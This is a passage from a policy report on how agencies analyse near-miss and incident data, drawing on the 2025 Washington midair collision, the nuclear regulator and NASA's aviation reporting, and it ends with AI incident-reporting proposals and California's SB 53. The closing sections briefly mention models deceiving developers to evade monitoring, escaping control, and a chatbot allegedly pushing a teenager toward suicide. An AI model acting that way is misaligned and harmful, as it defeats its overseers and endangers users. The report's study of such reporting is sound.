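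The figures in the last row are inconsistent. At 5.6 encounters a month, 348 encounters would take about 62 months, but the stated period is 86 months. The difference is two years, so FAA may have left two years out, though NTSB does not explain the discrepancy. Over the full 86 months, the rate would be about 4 a month.

People reported far fewer events than radar recorded. Pilots may not have noticed an encounter, or may have considered it normal because they had the helicopter in sight. Even mandatory reports were not always filed. A former quality specialist at the airport's control tower told the NTSB that most losses of the required spacing went unreported, and that managers often discouraged reporting because it made the tower "look bad".

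Radar also showed that between January 2024 and January 2025, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights through the northern part of Route 4, where the collision happened, rose above the route's altitude ceiling at least once.

### Why Washington looked ordinary

The FAA and ASIAS, a programme in which airlines and the government share safety data, both analysed collision risk in aggregate. Neither identified Washington as an outlier. From February 2020 to February 2025, the airport had 13.9 urgent alerts per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports.

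This rate had a proper denominator, but it could not show the danger at the crossing. The equipment suppresses urgent alerts below 900 feet, because they would otherwise go off during many normal landings, and jets landing on runway 33 cross Route 4 at around 300 feet. On the night of the collision, the jet's crew heard the milder warning, "Traffic, traffic", about 20 seconds before impact, but they never received an instruction to climb. The milder warnings still sound at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them in a form that analysts could collect. ASIAS had identified some risk near two bridges farther from the airport, where the urgent alerts still worked.

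The national analyses also combined all the traffic at each airport. A helicopter hazard at one crossing is hard to see in such a total, particularly when runway 33 took only about 7% of landings from the south. An analyst would have needed to count encounters by location and aircraft type to find it.

Comparing helicopter routes might have worked better than comparing alert rates. Most routes on the FAA's nine helicopter charts had no published altitude, and those that did were above 1,000 feet except around Washington and Los Angeles, so there would have been very few places to check. FAA rules required a review of each chart every year, but the agency could not produce records of any review for Washington.

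### Reviewing encounters one at a time

By 2022, the FAA also had software to look for this kind of hazard. It scans radar data, scores each encounter by distance and closing speed, and sends the riskiest to human reviewers. From June 2022 to May 2025, it sent them 874 encounters from near the airport. NTSB chair Homendy told Congress in her testimony, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, that the reviewers classed none of the 874 as a near midair collision.

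The FAA's definition of a near midair collision includes incidents in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other. At the rates above, between 130 and 180 encounters on Routes 1 and 4 would have been that close between June 2022 and the collision. The software may not have selected all of them, and the words "was possible" leave room for judgement. But a total of zero suggests that the reviewers were applying a different definition.

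The NTSB found that reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Under visual separation, a helicopter can pass close to a jet without breaking one. The reviewers did not normally search for voluntary reports of the same event. An FAA safety manager acknowledged that reviewers could disagree about whether a collision had been possible.

Even a careful reviewer may reasonably pass every encounter in a series that is dangerous as a whole. Suppose that each of the 85 closest radar events had a 1 in 500 chance of ending in a collision. (This probability is invented.) A reviewer who called any one of them harmless would be right 99.8% of the time. But there were about 26 such events a year, so the expected number of collisions is

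26 × 1/500 ≈ 0.05 a year,

or one about every 19 years. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is about 41%. No reviewer would see this risk in a single case file, because it depends on how often such cases occur.

In 2022 FAA began to address this with a process that combined reviews of individual encounters with aggregate analysis, to show each control tower where its risks lay. It withdrew the process for revision after three months. When NTSB completed its report in January 2026, FAA was still testing the revised version in a few areas and had no date for using it nationwide.

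### Who could see the data, and who was told

PSA Airlines studied its own pilots' reports and the airline data in ASIAS, where new data took three to six months to appear. It had no access to the radar counts and had not identified a heightened risk of hitting a helicopter at Washington. The Army did not belong to ASIAS or analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety. Its near-miss system held 24 events from October 2019 to February 2025, none near the airport. The public could once search the FAA's database of near midair collisions, but the FAA stopped adding to it in 2021 during a software change.

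Helicopter crews often did not know that they had been in a close call. Collision alerts sound only in aircraft that carry the alerting equipment, so a helicopter without it can set off an alert in a jet without the helicopter crew knowing. The FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's pilot or operator afterwards. Several Army pilots believed that staying below the route's altitude ceiling kept them clear of jets. One, who had flown Route 4 about 200 times, told investigators that a conflict with traffic for runway 33 had "never even crossed his mind".

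Telling operators about alerts can lead them to change their procedures. One helicopter operator did so after learning that its aircraft had been setting off alerts in arriving jets. This is a single example, and the NTSB gives no figures on whether alerts fell afterwards, but sending a notice takes little effort. Notices also have to be prompt, because the aircraft involved can be hard to identify later. When analysts tried to identify the other aircraft in the 366 alerts after the event, they could do so confidently in only a third of cases.

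### The controllers' warning

Some of the airport's controllers had understood the problem without most of these data. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area as the 2025 accident. Controllers then formed a working group on helicopters, which proposed moving that stretch of Route 4 east, over a highway and away from the approach to runway 33. One member told investigators that the group sent the proposal to the tower's manager and got no formal answer. The group raised the idea again in later years. Another member recalled hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security".

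In 2022 the group made a more modest request, asking FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots and controllers would take extra care there. One was where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The controllers had chosen the hotspots by looking at where automatic reports from FAA's own software clustered, while the official reviewers were judging each report separately.

In 2023, the FAA's charting office received the request to add hotspots, along with proposals to redraw some helicopter zones because of noise complaints. It redrew the zones but did not add the hotspots, because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement" and were not in the specification for that kind of chart.

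The evidence is stronger for the hotspot request than for the proposals to move the route. The manager of the charting office confirmed in testimony that the hotspot request was made and refused. The NTSB could not obtain any document recording the route proposals or any reply to them, so that account depends on what members remembered after the collision had killed 67 people.

### Missing analysis or refusal to act

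The NTSB's summary page, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the FAA's failures to review the available data and to act on recommendations as separate parts of the probable cause, without ranking them. The probable cause also includes the placement of the route, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of errors in their altimeters, so better use of near-miss data was only one of several things that might have prevented the accident.

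Of the two failures, the refusal to act probably mattered more. Moving the route would have removed this conflict regardless of what the crew saw or how busy the controller was. One near miss, a chart and a calculation of the distance between the two flight paths were enough to justify moving it, even without a database. The FAA could also have taken the easier step of requiring controllers to hold helicopters north or south of the airport while a jet landed on runway 33. Controllers often did this already, but at their own discretion.

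The lack of analysis made the refusal easier. The controllers knew where the danger was, but there is no sign that they could say how often aircraft came within 500 feet of each other there, or that half of the flights on that stretch exceeded the ceiling. An official could more easily dismiss a local group's opinion than such figures. The national analysis may even have weakened the controllers' case, since anyone who checked their concern against the alert rates would have found that the airport was safer than average.

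The FAA has a partial defence. By its main indicator, 113 airports looked worse than Washington, and the controllers named three hotspots, only one of which had a collision. An agency cannot redraw its airspace in response to every concern, and there may have been a good security reason for keeping the route. But this defence is much weaker for the hotspots, because the controllers were asking only for a warning on a chart.

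The case meets the test for a loss better than the General Motors case does. The information existed before the accident. Analysing it was feasible, because ASIAS supplied the main radar counts within weeks, and FlightGlobal reported the figure of 15,214 on 11 March 2025, the day NTSB released it. FAA could also act, since it removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March, 44 days after the collision. Removing it in 2013 or 2023 would have been harder politically, but the agency already had the power.

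### What the investigators recommended

NTSB made 50 recommendations in January 2026, 33 of them to FAA. Several concern near-miss data.

The board asked FAA to create an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters and their locations. The definition matters because the same radar data yield 15,214, 210 or 85 events, depending on the distances chosen. A public database would give airlines, the Army and local helicopter operators information previously available only to FAA and ASIAS. It would also need to include the number of flights as a measure of exposure. Distance alone is a crude measure of risk, because two aircraft moving apart are safer than two flying toward each other at the same distance. FAA's software already accounts for closing speed.

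NTSB also recommended that everyone involved in a near midair collision or an urgent alert be notified promptly, while the data still exist and there is time to act on them. It asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office had audited NHTSA after the General Motors recall, to examine how air traffic control facilities manage safety and share data, and to publish the results. FAA would then have to make sure that the facilities worked with outside operators.

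These remedies were still incomplete in late 2026. FAA's first formal answers to the recommendations appeared in May. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that the agency said it was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions, but that for many other recommendations it said only that it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" them. FAA promised its next update on all the recommendations by 31 May 2027. The inspector general planned to begin the audit by September 2026.

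In September, NTSB called FAA's answers to 11 of its 33 recommendations unacceptable. According to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*, the board specifically mentioned only one of the 11 in its public comment, the answer on ADS-B In, which displays nearby traffic in the cockpit, so it is unclear whether the board accepted the answers on the database and on prompt notice.

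Congress had not settled the matter either. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the House had passed one safety bill by 396 votes to 10, while a rival Senate bill had fallen one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The NTSB had said in March that the House bill, as then revised, would address its recommendations once agencies completed the actions the bill required.

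The FAA has done more about the airspace itself. It has suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in most controlled airspace and audited its helicopter charts nationwide. Even so, Skores (2026) reported in August, in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter*, that aircraft were still flying too close together. In November the National Academies, which advise the government on science, warned of continuing risks at the airport and called for stronger safety oversight, according to Ryan (2026) in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*.

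### A rule that links signals to decisions

A definition, a database and prompt notice would all give people better information. But the controllers already knew enough in 2022 to mark the right place, and no one was required to decide whether they were right. An organisation that collects near-miss data therefore also needs a rule for what happens when the data, or its own staff, point to a hazard. The Washington case suggests that this rule should have four parts.

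| Part of the rule | What happened in Washington | What the rule should require |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | FAA had no standard measure of how many close encounters were too many | A set number of events at one place opens a case |
| Named owner | The request for hotspots ended with an office that dealt with chart specifications | One official who can change the route, or take the case to someone who can |
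| Deadline | Members of the group recalled no formal answer to proposals dating back to 2013 | A date for the decision, not just for a reply |
| Written reason for declining | A controller remembered hearing a reason, but NTSB found no record of it | A signed explanation of why the risk is acceptable, sent to those who raised it |

Setting the threshold is partly a statistical problem. Suppose ten radar events in a calendar year, each with two aircraft within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically of each other, were enough to open a case. Washington averaged 26 a year, so it would usually have reached ten in under five months. If events follow a Poisson distribution, an airport that averages five a year would reach ten in only about 3% of years. The right number depends on how many events other airports have, so the FAA would first need to count them at every airport. It should then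 apply the rule to particular places, such as a crossing of two routes, rather than to whole airports.

The threshold for an investigation should use automatic counts where they exist, because a threshold based on staff reports gives managers who fear an investigation a reason to discourage reporting, as managers at the Washington tower allegedly did. But a count should not be the only way to open a case. The 2013 near miss was a single event, and controllers understood it best. A documented warning from staff who work with the hazard should also require a decision.

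The owner needs enough authority to deal with the hazard. At the FAA, a tower manager could propose a change to a helicopter route, but only a regional director could approve it. The charting office could decide what to print but could not judge whether the route was safe. Such a rule would have required the office, when it rejected the hotspots, to pass the underlying concern to the regional director. If a hazard involves two organisations, as this one involved the FAA and the Army, the rule should also specify who decides when they disagree.

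Deadlines for replies are common, but an agency can meet one without deciding anything. The NTSB gives agencies 90 days to respond to its recommendations, and a reply that a proposal is under review is enough. The FAA's answers in May 2026 appeared on the last day. In 2016 the board asked the FAA to use two earlier collisions as examples in controllers' training, and the two agencies exchanged letters until 2023, when the board closed the matter as unacceptable. A better rule would set a date for the decision and specify a temporary precaution that takes effect if the date passes without a decision. In Washington, the precaution could have been a requirement to hold helicopters clear whenever a jet was landing on runway 33.

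The process for answering NTSB recommendations is a useful model for the written reason. The FAA explains on its database of these recommendations that a recipient does not have to do what the board proposes, but must formally state what it is or is not doing and why. The controllers' working group had no right to such an answer. If it had, the charting office's reason would have looked inadequate, because the office explained why hotspots did not belong on the chart but not why pilots could do without the warning. The security reason might have held up. Someone with the right clearance could have checked whether the government needed that exact path, and whether it needed it while runway 33 was in use.

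NTSB has argued for ADS-B In since 2008, and FAA has repeatedly declined in writing to require it. In NTSB's simulation of the 2025 collision, the system would have given the jet's crew their first alert 59 seconds before impact. A written refusal can still be a bad decision, but these refusals are on the public record with FAA's reasons, so NTSB, the victims' families and Congress can challenge them. Nobody outside FAA could challenge its decision to leave Route 4 where it was, because there was no public record that anyone had asked FAA to move it.

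## Choosing who does the analysis

In Washington, the FAA drew the helicopter route, controlled the traffic on it and judged whether the close calls there mattered. An agency in that position may be slow to find fault with itself. An outside analyst is freer to criticise but may lack the data, or the power to change anything. Governments and industries have tried five main arrangements, and the table roughly rates each on six tests.

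| Who analyses | Access to data | Expertise | Independence | Reporters' trust | Power to act | Public scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own office | Good, and it can demand more | Depends on budget | Weak if it answers to the licensing staff | Low | High | Moderate |
| A neutral third party | Only what people choose to send | High | High | High | None | Good if it publishes records |
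| An industry pool | Very good on daily operations | High | Independent of the regulator, but not of the industry | High among members | Over members only | Low |
| An independent investigator | Very good after an accident | High | High | Moderate | Can only recommend | High |
| Outsiders using open data | Only what the collector publishes | Varies | High | Low if reports name people or companies | None | Very high |

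American aviation uses all five, so a government does not have to pick just one.

### The regulator's own office

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, created an analysis office after an accident that began like an earlier incident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and let cooling water escape. A gauge misleadingly showed plenty of water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. They noticed the open valve in time to prevent damage to the reactor. On 28 March 1979 the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a similar reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there took more than two hours to stop the leak, and part of the core melted.

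Davis-Besse's owner, the reactor manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC all analysed the 1977 incident. Callan (1998), then head of the NRC's staff, wrote in *Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities* that the agency's analysis had not been comprehensive and that nobody had passed the lessons to the company running Three Mile Island. Thirteen months before the accident there, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had urged the company to give operators more precise instructions, but it did not do so. The NRC learned only after the accident that a Swiss plant, Beznau, had had a nearly identical incident in 1974.

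The NRC's predecessor set up an office in 1972 to evaluate incident reports. It never had a full staff, according to a 1979 paper by NRC officials, and a reorganisation in 1975 abolished it. Plants kept sending reports, under rules that varied from plant to plant and did not separate serious events from trivial ones. In 1978 GAO found that the NRC had no systematic way of analysing them. The commissioners asked for a briefing in February 1979, but the Three Mile Island accident happened before the staff could give it.

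In July 1979 the commissioners approved a new Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data. *Reactor Operating Experience Task Force Report* (Ader, Barker and colleagues, 2003) describes a disagreement among the staff about how independent the office should be. The head of the staff wanted it to report to the director of reactor regulation, whose department licensed the plants. The commissioners had it report to the head of the staff, so that it could criticise the licensing department's decisions without going through that department. They also told each department to keep some analysts, knowing that this would duplicate work.

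The office looked for patterns in incident reports, sent lessons to plants and assessed how well the agency was learning. It studied events that could have led to a serious accident and kept a database of failures in which one cause disabled several components. It published reports on its work from 1984 to 1998. In 1987 the NRC added emergency response, performance indicators and technical training to the office's duties.

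By 1998 the NRC's separate analysis office had about 90 posts. Callan proposed closing it and dividing its work among other departments, which he expected would save about ten posts. He argued that the NRC needed a separate office less than it had in 1979, because reporting rules and inspections had improved and the industry now had its own institute to study incidents. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) records that the commissioners agreed but asked for the analysis to remain independent of licensing.

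In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed for that purpose, still held in the pressurised water. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable and that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up relevant experience. In its reviews, the NRC generally no longer looked for trends in failures. Its research department had inherited most of the analysis but seldom began a study unless the reactor regulation department asked for one. The analysis had therefore come to depend on the department responsible for licensing, which the commissioners had wanted to prevent.

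The evidence that closing the NRC's analysis office caused the damage at Davis-Besse is mixed. *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (NRC, 2002), a set of working notes from the inquiry, compares more than 80 staff in the old office with 2.5 working on operating experience in the research department. The comparison exaggerates the loss, because more than half of the old posts were in training and emergency response. Callan's plan gave the research department 30 posts for the analysis, falling to 24 a year later. Plants had also been reporting corrosion from leaks for more than 30 years. In 1993, when the analysis office was still open, the NRC accepted the industry's view that inspections would find a leaking nozzle before it did serious damage.

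Ader and colleagues found that, after the closure, the NRC had not made anyone responsible for coordinating the scattered work, and that its staff tracked trends but seldom worked out what they meant. An analysis office is easy to cut in a quiet period because the accidents it prevents do not appear in any budget. A regulator that wants to keep one should give it a director with the authority to start studies, and should publish its findings each year so that outsiders notice if the work stops.

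### A neutral third party

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. In December, TWA flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA began a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. The FAA soon decided that the programme would work better if a body with no enforcement role received and analysed the reports, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009). NASA agreed to do this, partly because it wanted the reports for its own human factors research, as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

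Pilots have a selfish reason to report their mistakes to NASA. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA may still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read each report within five working days and give it a broad category. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record. They then select some reports for full analysis, which means coding them in detail and sometimes telephoning the reporter. NASA returns the top strip of the form, with the reporter's name and address, to the reporter as proof of filing. It destroys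 the original and puts the coded, anonymous record in a public database.

Destroying the original reports makes NASA's promise of confidentiality believable, since nobody can leak or subpoena a name that is no longer on file. But it also means that an analyst who notices a pattern two years later cannot ask the reporters what they saw.

Linda Connell, then director of NASA's reporting system, told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20%, and that funding had been flat since 1997. That interview is probably more than a decade old. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, so the share may well be smaller now.

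The public database therefore contains only some of the reports that people chose to send. FAA guidance warns against using it to measure trends or to compare how common different events are, and recommends it for identifying hazards. NASA's alerts are a good example. When its analysts read about a confusing chart or a broken beacon, they send an alert to whoever can fix it. They sent about 1,560 between 2014 and 2023, or one for every 600 reports. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on a closed stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway.

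NASA cannot order anyone to make a change. The system works well for cheap local repairs that the recipient has no reason to resist. But for an expensive or unpopular change, such as moving a helicopter route, a neutral analyst needs a regulator that is required to respond.

### An industry pool

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Before then, no single utility had the resources to study incidents at every other plant. INPO studies them and sends the lessons to all its members. By 1998 Callan considered it strong, credible and independent enough to help justify closing the government's office. But more than 20 years after INPO was founded, Davis-Besse's managers were found to be unaware of corrosion at other plants.

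Aviation's version is ASIAS, the data-sharing programme that did not identify Washington as an unusual risk. Since it began in 2007, airlines have contributed their employees' voluntary safety reports and flight-recorder data, after removing the names of the company and crew. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve each analysis.

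The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) describes the first six years of the FAA's data-sharing programme. In that time the programme grew from 11 airlines to 44, which flew 95% of the country's airline operations. It held 136,000 employee reports and recorder data from nine million flights. An airline could compare its own figures with those of similar airlines, which it could not do alone. One study of false terrain warnings in northern California helped analysts find other places with the same problem.

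Recorder data covered only about 41% of airline operations, and one airline captured just 60–75% of its recordings because it lacked the staff to download them. Airlines also categorised employee reports differently, so MITRE used software to help recode them into a common scheme.

ASIAS had produced few changes for its size. Of the 76 safety measures that a joint government and industry team had adopted since 2007, five came from the confidential data. The count is only a rough guide, because some measures can matter much more than others. The FAA wanted ASIAS to predict risks before any incident occurred and planned to reach that stage by 2018. When auditors returned in 2021, ASIAS covered 99% of airline operations, but the FAA did not expect full predictive tools until 2025. The FAA also lacked a robust process for deciding which requests for analysis should come first.

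The auditors' main criticism was that the FAA's own inspectors could not see the results. Only about 70 accounts gave FAA staff access to the confidential part of ASIAS. The FAA office responsible for spotting national safety trends told the auditors it could not do its job properly without that data. Of the 292 surveyed inspectors and analysts who knew of ASIAS, 216 (74%) thought seeing national trends would improve their oversight. Almost half of the staff the auditors contacted did not reply, and those who wanted more data may have been more likely to respond.

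The FAA replied that airlines had not supplied the information to be used for surveillance. This concern is reasonable, because participation is voluntary and an airline could leave if it expected inspectors to use its reports against it. But the auditors asked only for combined trends with the airlines' identities removed, which ASIAS could have shared without breaking its promise to the airlines. An inspector could learn, for example, that crews of a certain aircraft often approach too fast without learning which airline employs them. The FAA promised in 2009 and agreed again in 2013 to share such trends, but inspectors still did not have them in 2021.

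### An independent investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate anyone. Wei and Heim attribute some of its success to this and to a procedure that lets companies and outside experts take part in an investigation. Companies cooperate partly because they get access to the evidence. The board can also criticise the regulator, as it did over Washington.

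The board's investigators can combine records from several agencies, as they did at Washington, but they usually arrive only after a serious accident, which limits their value for aggregate analysis. They also may not have routine access to near-miss data. In 2013, for example, the board had to ask for access to ASIAS.

Congress once considered a similar board for nuclear power. It required the NRC to commission a study of the idea, and Elliott, Rowden and Fowler (1985) carried out part of it for Brookhaven National Laboratory. Brookhaven judged the NRC's investigations competent and suggested improvements, which the agency adopted in an in-house programme. The NRC later cited that programme to Congress as evidence that it could already investigate independently. The programme's investigators had not previously licensed or inspected the plant in question, which removed one conflict of interest,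 but they still worked for the agency whose rules might have been at fault.

### Outsiders using open data

Outsiders have found patterns that official analysts missed. The Wisconsin trooper who explained the General Motors switch defect used NHTSA's public complaints, and insurance researchers calculated crash rates by combining federal crash reports with Waymo's mileage. Neither needed permission, and publishing reports also lets people check whether an agency has overlooked something, which is hard when the reports are confidential.

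But outsiders have no duty to analyse the reports. NASA's staff ran about 200 database searches on request between 2014 and 2023, including 58 for the FAA, 43 for airlines and 12 for the media. Members of the public also search online about 2,100 times a month, but most of those searches probably concern a particular event or topic. Outsiders also cannot call the person who filed a report or inspect a broken part, so they can raise a suspicion more easily than confirm it.

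Another problem with independent databases of AI incidents is that they rely mainly on public sources. Wei and Heim point out that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an event, and that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than companies. A news report may describe what a chatbot told a user, but it seldom includes which version of the model was running or which safeguard failed.

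### Confidentiality or publication

People who run voluntary reporting schemes usually want confidentiality, because they expect it to bring more reports and franker ones. Researchers, journalists and injured people tend to want publication, because secrecy lets an agency or industry keep quiet about a known danger, as with the FDA's unpublished surgical stapler reports.

Some evidence suggests that protection encourages reporting. In a survey of health care providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the Flight Safety Foundation also describes a change in behaviour after the FAA introduced a protected reporting programme for air traffic controllers. Controllers' reports rose from about 1% of NASA's annual intake to about 10%, and NASA's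 staff found them more candid and detailed. However, NASA had also started to receive automatic copies of reports filed with the new programme, so some of the rise may not reflect a greater willingness to report.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hazard causes ten near misses a year, and that people report half of them under a confidential scheme but only a fifth under a public one. If the reports follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of having at least two on file after a year is 96% under the confidential scheme and 59% under the public one. Suppose also that somebody always notices the connection once two reports are public. The confidential scheme is then better only if its analysts notice the connection in at least 62% of the cases where they have two or more reports. An office that reads everything will easily do that, but one with a backlog like the FDA's may not. Confidentiality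 is therefore easier to justify when the office can prove that it reads the reports.

The two sides are often arguing about different kinds of secrecy. A scheme can hide the person who reported, the company involved or the event itself. NASA hides the person and usually the company, but publishes an account of the event. ASIAS keeps all three from the public. Pilots' candour depends mostly on keeping their identity secret, so NASA can publish thousands of accounts a year and still receive record numbers of reports.

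Hiding the company is harder in a small industry. A reader may not be able to tell which of 44 airlines a report concerns, but a description of a product's features could be enough to identify one of six AI developers. A reporting scheme for a small industry can delay publication, combine similar events or leave out technical details. It can also give approved researchers access to the full records under a confidentiality agreement. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a review of a NASA survey of pilots, noted that other agencies had found ways to release sensitive data to appropriate researchers.

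The case for secrecy is weaker for serious harm. The law can compel companies to report deaths, so regulators do not have to rely on goodwill to receive those reports, and the public has a stronger claim to know. Companies may still not be candid when compelled to report, but a regulator can check a report of a death against hospital or police records, whereas it seldom has any independent record of a near miss.

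### Whether people stop reporting when they hear nothing back

Safety specialists widely believe that people report less when they hear nothing back, and hospital staff often mention a lack of feedback when researchers ask why they do not report. The effect is plausible but hard to separate from other reasons, such as long forms and fear of blame. People may also find it easier to complain about feedback than to admit they did not have time.

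Some companies left the American railway scheme because they thought it ineffective, which is some evidence from behaviour. But the companies made that decision, not their train crews, and a company can consider a scheme ineffective even if it receives regular feedback.

Reports to NASA's aviation system grew from about 400 a month in its early days to 8,841 a month in 2023, even though reporters get little individual feedback. Most get back only the strip from their form, and perhaps a telephone call, but the strip is valuable because it proves that the pilot qualifies for protection from a penalty. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports, which has more than 33,000 email subscribers, so pilots can see that somebody reads the reports. Online forms have made reporting easier too. The growth alone therefore doesn't show how much feedback matters.

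An agency could cheaply test whether feedback encourages people to report again. It could send a random half of its voluntary reporters a short note on what happened to their report, then compare how many in each group report again within two years. To keep the reporters anonymous, a third party could hold the contact details and return only the totals. Even without a trial, a scheme has good reason to send feedback, because the person who reported a hazard can often say whether the repair worked.

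### Proposals for AI

Many commentators want a confidential scheme for AI like NASA's, in which a neutral body receives voluntary reports from developers and their staff. Wei and Heim see advantages in this because reporters may trust a body that cannot punish them, and because such a body has less reason than a regulator to avoid collecting reports that would make it look bad.

They also doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily. Airlines gain little by hiding a hazard from each other, whereas AI developers compete over technical details that an analyst would need to see. Some of the FAA's voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. The close cooperation between the FAA and airlines might also look like regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it oversees. AI systems cause harm in many industries, so no single group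 of professionals sees most incidents the way pilots and controllers do in aviation.

A neutral body for AI would also have to protect reporters from lawsuits. The FAA can promise pilots not to fine them, but AI companies worry about being sued. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a careful written account of a harm is what an injured person's lawyer would want to find. He points to a case about social media addiction in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in March 2026, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. Lawmakers could bar courts from using the report itself but still let them use the company's logs and emails. This would encourage candour without taking away evidence that injured people could have obtained anyway.

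In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published Dixon and Frase's proposal for a hybrid scheme that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. The scheme would be federated, with one national authority setting minimum requirements and other agencies adapting them to their own fields. A health regulator could ask about patients and a transport regulator about vehicles, but both would record the same basic facts in the same way.

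Having several reporting channels fits the evidence better than having one, because developers, business customers and users each see different incidents. But it also makes the reports harder to pool, since each additional channel creates duplicates and another chance for the categories to diverge. Even if every channel uses common fields, an office has to hold the combined file, match reports of the same event and have the authority to correct the coding. The NRC's experience after 1999 suggests that if the law does not name that office, each agency may assume another is doing the work.

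Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents and recommend changes, separately from the regulators who enforce the rules. This separation would let investigators examine whether a rule or a regulator contributed to the harm. The agency would be expensive if serious incidents were rare, because it would have to keep people who can test advanced models on staff between investigations. A small permanent team that can call in outside experts would cost less. The team could analyse near misses between investigations, which would also address the main weakness of accident investigators.

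Voluntary cooperation has not produced such a system so far. McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies and governments would build compatible collections and share them. In June 2026, he wrote that this had not happened as he had hoped. He recommends that governments begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because governments already have ways to share information about software vulnerabilities and companies object less. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of AI incidents and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

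Starting with security is politically sensible and would give an agency practice in coding and pooling reports. But security reporting has a particular need for secrecy, because publishing an unrepaired vulnerability helps attackers. A government that later extends the scheme to other incidents should not carry over those secrecy rules unchanged. Until it extends the scheme, its analysts will receive no reports of harm from systems that nobody attacked, such as the companion chatbot that, according to a lawsuit McGregor mentions, influenced a teenager toward suicide.

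## What AI reporting laws collect and who must analyse it

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. Each law specifies who must file a report but is much less definite about what the office receiving the reports must do with them. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026, longer than the other two state laws, and offers the most to examine.

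### What California collects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All frontier developers must report four kinds of critical safety incidents.

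| Event | What makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

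A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Only the last row of the table covers near misses. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to tell the state.

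| Question | California's rule |
|---|---|
| How fast must the developer report? | Within 15 days of discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Which office receives the report? | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police |
| Who must read it? | Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public |
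| Must anyone pool the reports? | Only to produce an annual summary of the incidents Cal OES has reviewed |
| What is published? | The summary goes to the Legislature and the Governor from 1 January 2027; the reports are exempt from public records requests |
| Who else may see a report? | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, if Cal OES or the Attorney General chooses to send it |

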